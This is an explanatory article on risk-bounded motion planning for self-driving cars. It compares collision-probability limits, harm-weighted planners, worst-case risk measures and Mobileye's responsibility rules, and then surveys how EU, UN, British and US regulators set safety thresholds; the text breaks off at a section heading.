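# Keeping a self-driving car's collision risk below a set threshold: risk-bounded planning and the argument for white-box design

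## What risk-bounded planning is and where the white-box proposal came from

Risk-bounded planning is a way for a self-driving car to choose its next maneuvers. The car calculates the probability that each available plan ends in a collision, discards every plan whose probability is above a fixed limit, and picks the most useful of the rest, usually the quickest. Engineers developed the method for underwater vehicles and spacecraft before applying it to cars. In 2019, three researchers at Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi proposed organizing a car's whole decision-making software around such a limit, which policymakers would set. They called the design "white-box" and argued that self-driving cars will not spread widely without something like it.

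### Margin, penalty or limit

A self-driving car is waiting to turn left at an intersection, with no green arrow to give it right of way, as another car approaches from the opposite direction. The other car may be slowing to let it turn, or it may be driving straight on. Researchers call the waiting car the ego vehicle and the other road users agents. The planner is the part of the ego vehicle's software that decides whether to turn or wait. It receives an estimate of where everything is and what the agents may do next, and sends a path and a speed to the steering, throttle and brakes.

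The oldest approach is a fixed safety margin, such as a rule that the car turns only if the oncoming car is at least 50 meters away. This rule is easy to write and check, but the same margin covers very different risks, because an oncoming car travels 50 meters in six seconds at 30 km/h and in three seconds at 60 km/h. Khonji, Alyassi and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Agent Chance-Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path with Application to Risk-Aware Intelligent Intersection*, make this criticism of earlier systems for coordinating cars at intersections, which put a buffer around each vehicle. A large buffer made traffic overcautious, a small one made the system perform worse, and neither size had a clear relation to the probability of a crash. A margin can also stop a car altogether. Steppich and Gerdts (2026), in *Probability-Based Collision Risk Evaluation of Trajectories for Optimal Control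 Problems*, note that most of the planners they reviewed tolerate no collision risk, although human drivers accept a little. Such a planner may find no acceptable path and halt.

A penalty puts danger and delay on one scale. The truck planner in *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* (2026), for example, adds seven terms into one weighted sum, including a penalty that grows as a gap shrinks below the safe distance and a large fixed penalty once the gap to the vehicle in front is gone. For the left turn, suppose that waiting takes four seconds and that the designers have treated a collision as equivalent to 1,000 seconds of delay. (A real figure would be far higher, but the arithmetic works the same way.) The planner then turns whenever the probability of collision is below 0.4%. If waiting would take 20 seconds, because a line of cars follows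 the first, the planner accepts anything up to 2%. The designers set these limits only indirectly, through the 1,000-second figure, and that figure is hard to defend. Ono and Williams (2008), in *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, illustrate the difficulty with a robot submarine, where someone would have to decide what a scientific discovery is worth against the loss of the vehicle.

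With a hard limit of 0.1%, the car turns if the calculated probability of collision is 0.1% or less and otherwise waits, whether the turn would save four seconds or 20. Ono, Pavone and colleagues (2014), in *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*, argue that the people responsible for a mission usually want to state their requirement in this form. They cite the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity. Before each spacecraft entered the atmosphere, ground operators checked whether the probability of a safe landing was above a preset figure, 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity, to decide whether to correct its course.

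Advocates of the limit say less about its own weakness, which is that the planner ignores differences in risk below it. If one plan has a 0.001% chance of collision and another has a 0.09% chance but is half a second faster, a planner with a 0.1% limit chooses the faster one. The planner with the 1,000-second penalty would choose the slower one, because the extra risk adds a penalty of about 0.9 seconds, more than the half second saved. A designer can use both methods, and Steppich and Gerdts intend their measure of risk to serve in the objective and the constraints at once.

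Planners that limit risk, penalize failure, or keep safety margins are more alike mathematically than the arguments for them suggest. Ono and colleagues enforce a hard limit on risk by penalizing failure and having the computer search for the penalty at which the risk meets the limit. Ono and Williams convert a risk limit into safety margins. In their example, a racing driver wants the fastest lap with at most a 0.1% chance of hitting a wall. A good driver keeps a wide margin on the straight, where driving close to the wall gains nothing, and a narrow one at the corner, where it shortens the path. A planner with a risk limit may therefore still contain margins and penalties. The designs differ in which number a person has to supply and whether that number is a probability.

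Recent planners mix these forms. *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) sets a minimum distance between vehicles and a maximum probability of coming closer than that. *Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion* (2026) replaces a fixed margin with a "soft" limit, a penalty that stays near zero while the estimated risk is within its budget and climbs steeply beyond it. A soft limit always leaves the planner with some plan to follow, but the planner can exceed the limit when the other terms in the sum it minimizes are large enough.

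### The limit in symbols

Engineers call a limit on the probability of failure a chance constraint. Huang, Hong and colleagues (2019), in *Online Risk-Bounded Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Dynamic Environments*, who tried a risk-bounded planner on this very left turn in a driving simulator, write it in essentially this way:

$$\Pr(\text{Collision}_k \lor \text{Collision}_{k+1} \lor \dots \lor \text{Collision}_{k+H} \mid \mathcal{B}_k, \pi) \le \Delta$$

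Given the information the car has now, the probability that it collides at some point while following the plan must be at most Δ.

The left-hand side is the execution risk of the plan, and Δ is the risk bound. The plan π has branches, such as "wait one step; if the other car is still slowing, turn; if not, keep waiting." The planning horizon H is how far ahead the planner looks, in seconds or in decisions. The belief state 𝓑 is the set of probabilities the car assigns to the possible situations around it.

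For example, suppose the belief state assigns a 90% probability to the oncoming car slowing and 10% to it driving on, and that turning causes a collision half the time if the car drives on and never if it slows. The execution risk of turning now is 5%, fifty times a bound of 0.1%, so the ego vehicle waits. While waiting, it keeps measuring the other car's position and updates the belief state with each measurement. It may turn once the probability that the other car is driving on has fallen to 0.2%.

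In the system of Huang and colleagues, the car observes the other vehicles, updates its belief state, predicts their movements, computes a new plan, carries out the plan's first action and begins again, a cycle called replanning. The bound therefore covers one plan over one horizon, not an hour of driving. It also accounts only for what the belief state contains. If the car calculates a 0.2% chance that the oncoming car will drive on, but the true chance is 5%, the planner will still turn because the calculated risk satisfies the constraint.

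After such a turn, an investigator could read the 0.2%, the one-half and the 0.1%, and see which was wrong. "White-box" means that a person can read the quantities and rules that produced a decision. A black box gives only the decision. The usual example is a single neural network trained to turn camera images directly into a driving path.

### The proposal of 2019

In *Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Khonji, Dias and Seneviratne criticize the usual measure of safety, the number of crashes per million miles. They say it gives some estimate of overall performance in a particular environment but misses what is specific to each situation. A car with an excellent record may still have made a particular turn for no good reason. They also expect the public to want to know the reasoning behind individual events as self-driving cars become common. In a 2019 Khalifa University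 news item, *How Self-Driving Cars are Learning to Plan Under Uncertainty*, Khonji adds that developers train cars by repetition until someone judges them statistically safe, and that this judgment is biased toward the places where the testing happened.

Both complaints are fair, but the second also applies to the alternative. A calculated collision probability depends on models of how people drive, which come from drives recorded in particular places, while a crash rate is at least based on actual crashes.

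Khonji and colleagues propose carrying uncertainty through the whole chain of software, which they say the systems of their day did not do well enough. Perception detects objects and estimates the uncertainty in their type, outline and position. Intention recognition uses this information to estimate the probabilities of what each driver or pedestrian will do next. The planner combines both kinds of uncertainty to choose maneuvers within the risk bound, and control carries them out. In the left-turn example, if intention recognition passes on only its best guess, "slowing", the planner ignores the 10% chance of the opposite. It then calculates a risk of zero instead of 5%, so the turn would pass even the strictest limit.

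They also want cars to exchange radio messages over a range of about 300 meters, because every sensor has blind spots. Their example is a car deciding whether to overtake while an oncoming vehicle is still too far away for its onboard sensors to detect. The radio report of that vehicle's position and speed would add its own uncertainty to the calculation.

Planning a whole journey down to the angle of the steering wheel in one computation is too hard, so the architecture divides the work into layers:

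- A high-level planner chooses the route, applies the traffic rules and sets short-term objectives, such as clearing the intersection. When no plan within the limit reaches an objective, it changes the objective, and it can ask the passenger to accept, say, a later arrival.
- A short-horizon planner decides between turning and waiting. It treats the scene as a chance-constrained partially observable Markov decision process (CC-POMDP), a model of step-by-step decisions under incomplete information with a bound on the probability of failure.
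- A library of maneuvers supplies the options. It ranges from "accelerate" through "merge left" to "pass the front vehicle", and keeping it small keeps the search manageable. Each maneuver comes with a probabilistic flow tube, an average path plus the spread around it at each moment. Where the tubes of two vehicles overlap at the same time, there is a risk of collision.

Khonji and colleagues would have a "system operator or policymaker" set the limit, though their conclusion mentions only the policymaker. Their main reason for stating the limit as a probability is that it lets this person choose how cautious the car is "in a meaningful manner" and trade that caution against performance. A comparison with the other designs supports this. Raising a margin from 50 to 60 meters, or a collision penalty from 1,000 to 2,000 seconds, makes the car more careful by an amount that no regulator could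 state, whereas lowering the risk limit from 0.1% to 0.05% halves the permitted risk. Khonji and colleagues also expect precise safety measures to help with legislation and insurance, and eventually to persuade the public. If a passenger's goals cannot be met safely, analyzing the constraints can show where the risk comes from.

They do not propose a number, however, and they treat the risk a government would accept and the limit the planner enforces on each plan as the same threshold. They also raise the dilemma of a failing car that must either hit pedestrians or sacrifice its passenger, but a bound on the probability of collision does not rank collisions by severity.

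This paper proposes an architecture and a research agenda. It surveys existing components and describes how they should fit together, but reports no experiment. Its abstract and conclusion use the term "white-box" without defining it, in sentences that state a belief about what adoption will require. A second version, *A Risk-Aware Architecture for Autonomous Vehicle Operation under Uncertainty* (Khonji, Dias and colleagues, 2020), adds a simulation in which changing a risk parameter markedly changes how the car drives. The simulation doesn't establish that a car set to 0.1% would collide in no more than one plan in a thousand, which is much harder to test.

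### Roots at MIT

Most of the planning methods came from Brian Williams's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, including the submarine and racing driver examples of 2008. In *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems Under Bounded Risk*, Ono and colleagues (2013) presented a planner that lets a user set both a goal and a risk limit, such as reaching one place by way of another in half an hour while keeping the chance of failure under 0.001%. They demonstrated it in simulation on a personal aircraft and a cargo spacecraft. In *RAO*, Rodrigues Quemel e Assis Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016) introduced the search algorithm that the Khalifa architecture uses for its short-horizon planner. They tested it on restoring a power supply and on autonomous science missions.

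Huang, Jasour and colleagues (2018) then applied the same kind of model to traffic in *Hybrid Risk-Aware Conditional Planning with Applications in Autonomous Vehicles*. The planner controls one vehicle, while several others choose among maneuvers. Williams, in *Using Goal Structure to Perform Risk Assessment during Driving Maneuvers*, a set of slides about a driving aid named Geordi, applies the racing driver's problem to a highway on-ramp. The task is to find the fastest path to the goal while holding the chance of a crash to 0.1%.

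The two groups overlapped. Khonji wrote *Approximability of Constant-horizon Constrained POMDP* (2019) with Ashkan Jasour and Williams, and the architecture paper of the same year presents its method as an improvement on the earlier search algorithm. The Khalifa researchers mostly widened the scope. The left-turn study by Huang and colleagues assumes perfect sensors and treats other drivers' intentions as the main source of uncertainty, while the architecture is meant to account for perception errors as well. Khonji and colleagues also made the risk bound an instrument of public policy, whereas Huang and colleagues had treated it as a matter of driving style, which a user can choose in advance or the car can adjust to road conditions.

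Their later work has focused on making the calculation fast enough. The master's thesis *Risk-Aware Conditional Planning with Applications in Autonomous Vehicles* (Alyassi, 2020), by a co-author of the second architecture paper, identifies running time as the problem with existing planners of this type. *Dual Formulation for Chance Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path* (Alyassi and Khonji, 2023) recasts the planning problem so that its size grows far more slowly as the planner looks further ahead, and tests the new formulation on benchmark problems that include highway driving.

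## Choosing what to limit: collisions, harm or broken rules

Khonji and colleagues limit the probability of a collision, regardless of how severely it injures the people involved. Other researchers would limit the expected harm or the severity of the worst outcomes, or would replace probabilities with rules about who must keep clear of whom. Two planners with equally strict limits on different quantities can choose opposite maneuvers on the same street.

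### Any collision

A limit on collisions doesn't require anyone to judge injuries, such as how a broken leg compares with a death, because the outlines of two road users either touch or they don't. People can also count collisions afterward and compare the count with the forecast, which is harder to do with expected harm.

The drawback of limiting collision probability is that a scraped bumper counts as much as a dead pedestrian. Suppose a car can either squeeze past a parked van at walking pace, with a 0.2% chance of clipping its mirror, or swing out at 50 km/h, with a 0.05% chance of hitting a cyclist. A planner with a 0.1% limit has to reject the first path but is allowed to take the second.

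Counting collisions works even less well once a crash is almost unavoidable. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) describes a car programmed to rank avoiding other vehicles above everything except avoiding pedestrians and cyclists. It might accelerate for a 1% chance of escaping a crash when braking would have led to a certain but much milder one. Goodall is criticizing rule-following designs, but a planner that minimized the probability of collision would make the same mistake, because accelerating lowers that probability from 100% to 99%.

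### Probability times harm

Formal risk analysis avoids this by multiplying the probability of an event by its severity. In Goodall's example, a reactor with a 0.01% chance of a meltdown that would kill 10,000 people has an expected toll of one life. He then uses a table from a Google patent for a car that is stuck behind a truck and could change lanes to see the traffic light. Hitting a pedestrian has a severity of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, which gives a penalty of 1. Losing the camera's current view has a severity of 10 and a probability of 10%, which also gives 1. The figures are only illustrations, as Goodall points out, but any real system would need a similar table, and someone would have to defend its numbers.

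*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes the most detailed planner of this kind, developed at the Technical University of Munich. The planner starts each cycle by generating many candidate paths. A neural network forecasts each road user's position as a normal distribution around the most likely position, and the planner uses these forecasts to calculate the probability of a collision at each moment along each path.

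To estimate harm, the planner first works out how much a collision would change each party's velocity. For road users A and B with masses m and velocities v (speed and direction together), the change for A is the speed at which they meet, multiplied by B's share of their combined mass:

$$\Delta v_A = \left|\vec{v}_A-\vec{v}_B\right|\cdot\frac{m_B}{m_A+m_B}$$

If a 1,500 kg car hits a standing 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h, the pedestrian's velocity changes by about 48 km/h and the car's by about 2 km/h. A second formula, fitted to American crash records, turns this change into a number H between 0 and 1:

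$$H = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,c_0-c_1\Delta v-c_{\text{area}}}}$$

H is the probability of an injury of grade three or higher on the Abbreviated Injury Scale. The coefficients differ between people inside vehicles and people without protection, and c_area depends on which side of a vehicle is hit. The model deliberately leaves out age and gender. A path's risk to each road user is the highest value of collision probability times harm along that path.

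The planner compares these risks with a "maximum acceptable risk". It may choose a path above that value only if there is no other option, and then it chooses by risk alone, ignoring comfort and travel time. As with a soft limit, the car always has some path to follow. Geisslinger's doctoral dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), shows the effect with a car behind a slow scooter on a rural road, with trucks coming the other way. The car overtakes when there is no maximum but stays behind when the maximum is one in ten million, although no rule about overtaking or safe gaps requires it to. The planner has to look two seconds ahead for this to work. If it looks only one second ahead, it cannot properly assess the risk of overtaking and may enter situations without foreseeing the danger.

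The planner chooses among the acceptable paths by weighing travel time and comfort against a risk score based on four principles. The dissertation gives cases where following only one of these principles leads to a choice many people would reject.

- The Bayes principle favors the lowest average risk. On its own, it would expose one person to a 50% chance of the greatest harm (1.0) to spare two people a 50% chance each of a harm of 0.6.
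- The equality principle favors the smallest differences in risk between people. On its own, it would prefer certain, maximal harm to two people over a 10% chance of slight harm to one of them.
- The maximin principle, which Geisslinger takes from John Rawls's theory of justice, favors the path whose worst possible harm is smallest, however unlikely that harm is. On its own, it would accept certain harms of 0.6 and 0.5 to avoid a 50% chance of 1.0 for each person.
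- The responsibility principle gives less weight to the risk of people who create the danger, for instance by breaking a traffic rule, but never reduces that weight to zero.

Geisslinger tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenes, some taken from recordings of real traffic and some designed to be dangerous. The other road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car, so he left out the responsibility principle. He took the weights for the other three principles (0.53 for Bayes, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for maximin) from an online survey of 247 people, which he does not consider representative. The table adds up the harm from all the simulated crashes.

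| Planner | Ego vehicle | All other road users | Pedestrians, cyclists and similar (included in the previous column) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk term | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Selfish (own risk only) | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Bayes only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Maximin only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |

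Most of the improvement comes from considering risk at all, since even the selfish planner nearly halves the total harm. Compared with the selfish planner, the mixture of principles cuts harm to pedestrians and cyclists by more than half, but harm to the ego vehicle rises by 0.51. Harm to people in other vehicles also rises, from 3.16 to 4.23 (calculated by subtracting one column from the other). These totals are small enough for a few crashes to change them. In the 2022 paper, which weighted the principles equally, the selfish and ethical planners caused similar harm to other road users.

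Adding a maximum acceptable risk of one in 100,000 lowered the total from 15.21 to 12.00, but tightening the limit to one in a million brought it back up to 12.73. Geisslinger attributes the increase to a very cautious car slowing down or stopping and being hit from behind by simulated traffic that cannot react. *Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making*, a 2023 paper on the same planner, had reported that lower limits can reduce risk. The later figures suggest that this holds only up to a point, at least in a simulation where other vehicles don't brake.

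Multiplying probability by harm can give a small chance of severe harm the same risk value as a larger chance of minor harm, a weakness that better data would not fix. A maximum risk of one in 100,000 allows either a one-in-100,000 chance of the greatest harm or a one-in-1,000 chance of a harm of 0.01, which many people would not regard as the same. The harm scale also treats death and serious injury alike, because Geisslinger and colleagues did not want to rank death against lifelong disability. Making the harm model more detailed can create other problems. Goodall imagines a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet, and a car that minimizes harm would always hit the one with the helmet.

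### The worst outcomes

An average can look small even when its worst cases are terrible, so some planners look at those cases directly. The value at risk (VaR) at level α is the lowest severity that the outcome will stay at or below with probability at least α. If f is the severity of the outcome,

$$\text{VaR}_\alpha(f)=\min\{d : \Pr(f\le d)\ge\alpha\}$$

The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is, roughly, the average severity of the worst 1 − α of outcomes. The exact definition is

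$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(f)=\inf_{\beta}\left\{\beta+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(f-\beta,0)\big]\right\}$$

A rulebook ranks rules by importance and includes a measure of how badly a path breaks each one. In *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, Wongpiromsarn (2026) gives every rule a risk measure and a threshold. A path breaks a rule only by the amount its risk for that rule exceeds the threshold.

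In the worked example, a car drives at 15 m/s toward pedestrians on the sidewalk 25 meters ahead. There is a 0.1% chance that one of them steps into the road whatever the car does. There is a further 0.9% chance that someone crosses if the car slows at all, taking this as an invitation, and a further 1% chance that someone crosses only if it brakes harder than 3 m/s². The severity of a collision is the square of the car's speed at impact. The car has four options:

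| Path | Chance of collision | Severity if it happens | Average severity | VaR at 99.9% | CVaR at 99% | CVaR at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed and lane | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 | 0 | 22.5 | 225 |
| Slow gently | 1% | 175 | 1.75 | 175 | 175 | 175 |
| Brake to a stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep speed, move over 1 m | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The most important rule is to hit nobody, followed by staying in the lane, and then by keeping traffic moving and passengers comfortable. With value at risk (VaR) at the 99.9% level and a threshold of zero, the best path is to keep speed and lane, because it satisfies the first rule and breaks no other. These settings are equivalent to a chance constraint of 0.001, because the VaR is zero exactly when the probability of no collision is at least 99.9%. At any level above 99.9%, that path fails. The car should then brake to a stop or,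 if the threshold for the lane rule allows it to leave the lane by a meter, move over.

Gentle slowing can rank first under CVaR, even though it has the highest average severity of the four paths. With a threshold of 175 and a level of 99.9%, keeping speed fails with a CVaR of 225, while gentle slowing just passes. Gentle slowing ranks first because it stays in the lane and holds up traffic less than a full stop would. At a level of 99% and the same threshold, keeping speed passes easily and ranks first again. Wongpiromsarn concludes that no path is best under every measure and threshold.

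Like a collision limit, VaR can miss a change in severity. At the 99.9% level, keeping speed would still score zero if the impact were twice as fast. CVaR responds to severity, but it depends entirely on the rarest events, for which a planner has the least data. The example also leaves out oncoming traffic, so moving over may look safer than it is. Wongpiromsarn based it on an incident in Romania in which a Tesla hit an oncoming car after swerving to avoid a person who had fallen onto the road.

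### Rules of fault

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), engineers at the driving-systems maker Mobileye, proposed keeping probabilities out of the driving decision. They observe that no car can rule out every crash, since a car boxed in on a highway cannot stop its neighbors from steering into it. But a car can avoid ever causing a crash. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, sets five rules for this: a car must not hit anyone from behind, must not cut in recklessly, must not insist on its right of way, must take care where visibility is poor, and must avoid any accident that it can avoid without causing another.

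The first rule becomes a minimum following distance:

$$d_{\min}=\max\left\{0,\; v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a_{\text{acc}}\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho\,a_{\text{acc}})^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right\}$$

v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates at a_acc during that time and then brakes at only b_min, while the front car brakes at b_max from the start. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is half a second, a_acc is 2 m/s², b_min is 4 m/s² and b_max is 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 meters before it brakes and 55.1 meters while braking, and the front car needs 25 meters to stop, so the safe distance is about 40 meters.

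Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car never hits the car in front if it keeps this distance and brakes as required whenever the gap becomes too short. The proof assumes that the car in front does not reverse or brake harder than a set limit. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a program that checks mathematical proofs about moving systems, to confirm that the following-distance rules prevent collisions. A planner that relies on forecasts of human behavior cannot offer such a guarantee.

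Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject statistical guarantees because demonstrating them would take too much driving. Human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per million hours, and the paper assumes that society will want machines to be a thousand times safer, with one per billion hours. Demonstrating that would take about a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles per hour, and changing one line of the planning software would mean starting again. Even a test that long would not be conclusive, because they prove that a system that averages one accident every N hours has at least a 13% chance of completing N test hours without one. For large N the chance is about 37%. They argue that simulation does not solve the problem, because a simulator that accurately reproduces traffic around one driving policy may not reproduce how people react to another.

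This argument is strong against proving safety by mileage alone, but weaker against a planner that calculates the risk of each maneuver, because that planner forecasts events far more common than deaths, which makes its forecasts easier to test. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also still use probability for sensing errors, and argue that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to validate that part.

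The rules also contain an accepted risk, set by their parameters. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the safe distance in the example grows from 40 to 45 meters. A regulator who chooses 8 saves five meters of road per car and accepts that some drivers who brake harder will be hit. That choice implies a probability of collision, even if nobody writes it down. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede much of this, saying that a higher assumed braking rate makes the model sounder and the driving more defensive, and that regulators should choose reasonable values. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) similarly argues that the line the model draws between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts.

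Assuming the worst about everyone would remove the hidden risk but make the car hardly usable. With no upper limit on the front car's braking, the distance in the example rises to 65 meters, as if every car ahead were standing still. In *Risk in Stochastic and Robust Model Predictive Path-Following Control*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2023) simulated an encounter with one other vehicle to compare a controller that kept the expected severity of a collision below a limit with one that planned for the worst case. The worst-case controller was far more cautious and strayed further from its intended path and speed. It performed poorly even when the uncertainty was moderate, and changing the tolerated risk did not help, because the controller ignored how likely the worst case was.

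A second objection is that a car designed around fault may prioritize avoiding blame over avoiding crashes. Geisslinger cites early studies that suggest this. The fifth rule partly addresses the objection by requiring a car to avoid accidents that others cause.

### Whose risk counts

Any of these quantities can cover the people in the ego vehicle, the people around it, or everyone. Goodall discusses another patent, in which a car driving between a large truck and a small car moves away from the truck, presumably because hitting the small car would do less damage overall. Over millions of miles, drivers of small cars would have slightly more crashes and truck drivers slightly fewer, and none of them would have agreed to it. Such shifts are hard to notice because they can be tiny in any one scene. Geisslinger found that the selfish and ethical planners usually produced almost the same path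 in a single scene and differed only in the totals.

The same encounter can also carry a different risk for each party. A car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot may have a clear view of that driver, who cannot see it. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) built a planner that estimates the risk from both sides, based on how well the others can predict the ego vehicle's movements. It can minimize the ego vehicle's risk ("egoistic"), the others' risk ("altruistic") or the average of the two ("collective"). They tested it on 683 scenes at T-junctions, merges and on a highway.

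Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective one lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the ego vehicle's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7%. At a T-junction, the egoistic car turned left ahead of the traffic, while the collective car let another vehicle pass first. Pure altruism did worst overall because it put the ego vehicle at considerable risk without consistently making the others much safer than the collective setting did. The percentages are changes in the planner's own risk estimates, not in injuries. The researchers set by hand how uncertain the other road users were about the ego vehicle, and the other vehicles did not react to it.

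Tolksdorf and colleagues criticize the Munich planner for estimating risk only from the ego vehicle's point of view. They also cite Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), who object in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that its principles can contradict one another. Geisslinger's own cases show such contradictions, which are his reason for combining the principles. The weights settle each conflict, but a survey of 247 people is a weak basis for choosing them.

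Most of this work distributes risk among people through weighted costs, but a hard limit also affects how risk is distributed. If the limit is 0.1% for everyone combined, a path that exposes one cyclist to a 0.09% risk is allowed, but a path that exposes each of six pedestrians to a 0.02% risk is not, because their risks add up to about 0.12%. A limit of 0.05% per person would rule out the first path and allow the second. This protects the cyclist but lets the total risk grow with the number of people exposed.

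## Setting the threshold and turning it into a limit on one plan

Khonji and colleagues left the choice of threshold to policymakers. Governments have since begun to specify how safe a self-driving car must be, but mostly without numbers. The European Union suggests a figure to manufacturers in a footnote, but it is expressed as deaths per hour of driving, while a planner requires a probability of collision over the next few seconds. Converting one into the other takes assumptions that can change the result a thousandfold.

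### What regulators have set

No EU, UN, British or US federal rule limits the collision probability of a single plan. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area or along a set route, or that park themselves. A manufacturer has to show that its vehicle is free of "unreasonable risk", defined as a higher overall risk to occupants and other road users than a manually driven vehicle poses in comparable services and situations.

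The manufacturer also chooses the acceptance criteria, which set how much remaining risk is tolerable and how to measure it. It must consider accident data, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the technology, where that information exists. The footnote gives an "indicative" criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, based on European crash statistics for cars and heavier vehicles. A manufacturer may use another metric or method if it can demonstrate the absence of unreasonable risk.

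Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, a guide from the Commission's research center, stress that the figure is only an example. They would compare a robotaxi with a taxi, a shuttle with a bus and a driverless freight vehicle with a truck, and they allow a manufacturer to count deaths per kilometer or per trip. They also point out that the accident totals behind any such figure don't separate careful drivers from the rest, and that the people involved in fatal crashes are not typical of careful drivers. They suggest that a manufacturer could allow for this by choosing a stricter threshold.

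The European Transport Safety Council objected to this arrangement when the regulation was a draft, arguing that authorities should set acceptable safety levels. An approval authority checks the manufacturer's reasoning, but two companies with similar vehicles could still use different thresholds, a large departure from the 2019 proposal.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), an amendment of March 2026, leaves the footnote unchanged but adds rules for automated valet parking at up to 30 km/h. For this use only, the approval authority sets the criteria for passing or failing, and the car must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in its path, a limit of zero that is more realistic in a parking garage than on a road.

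The 2022 regulation does limit some individual maneuvers, though not by probability. A car turning across oncoming traffic should not make the oncoming driver slow down. If heavy traffic makes that impractical, the time to collision (how long the oncoming car would take to reach the crossing point at its present speed) must still not fall below a minimum. This minimum depends on the oncoming car's speed, with an assumed reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking of 3 m/s². Under those assumptions, a driver at 50 km/h needs about 53 meters to stop, a distance the car covers in 3.8 seconds at that speed.

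This safety margin is measured in time, so the distance it requires changes with speed, which avoids the main fault of a fixed 50-meter rule. It still does not use the ego vehicle's information about the other driver, so the minimum is the same whether the oncoming car is signaling and braking or weaving between lanes.

Another of these rules, which covers vehicles that cut in front of the self-driving car, contains an accepted risk, much as Mobileye's braking assumptions do. If the car is closing on the other vehicle at 60 km/h and its passengers are wearing seat belts, it must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision at the moment of cutting in is above 1.64 seconds. Below that, the regulation allows that a crash may be unavoidable. The number of collisions the rule tolerates depends on how often other drivers cut in that sharply, and the rule gives no figure for how often they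 do.

The United Nations forum that harmonizes vehicle rules approved two parallel texts on automated driving in June 2026. UN News (2026) reported that automated driving must match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver. Countries adopt the first, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, through their own lawmaking. The second, Regulation No. 185, is for countries that recognize one another's vehicle approvals, and it is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified those countries of the draft on July 30, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth object within six months.

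The draft technical regulation contains no quantitative performance requirements, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley. The car "shall not cause a collision" and must try to reduce the severity of any collision it cannot avoid. The manufacturer has to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is below the level at which it becomes unreasonable. At a session recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, a co-chair of the drafting group explained that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on pass/fail criteria.

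Even the comparison with a human driver leaves the manufacturer much to decide. A proposal summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes the "competent and careful human driver" as a general concept. Manufacturers would explain how they apply it. They could model a reference driver, compare behaviors, or do both.

Britain uses almost the same standard. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles, which must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government published a draft in June 2026 with the consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026). According to *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, a ministerial announcement, the draft describes how such drivers behave under five themes: vehicle control,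 anticipating and reacting to hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users and adapting to road conditions. BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, expects the final version to go to Parliament in 2027. The Act also requires an "acceptably low risk" of committing a traffic infraction, which is worded like a chance constraint but has no numerical limit.

The United States had no federal regulation for automated driving in March 2026, as Sidley noted. NHTSA, the federal vehicle-safety agency, sought comments on the UN text in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), but Sidley thinks the country will almost certainly not adopt it. In July the agency began updating its voluntary guidance instead, and GlobalAutoRegs lists safety cases and validation among the possible chapters. California and other states run their own permit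 systems. A bill introduced in Congress in February would replace these with a federal framework. China's delegate told the UN working party in January 2026 that China's regulation follows the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions.

### Human drivers as a yardstick

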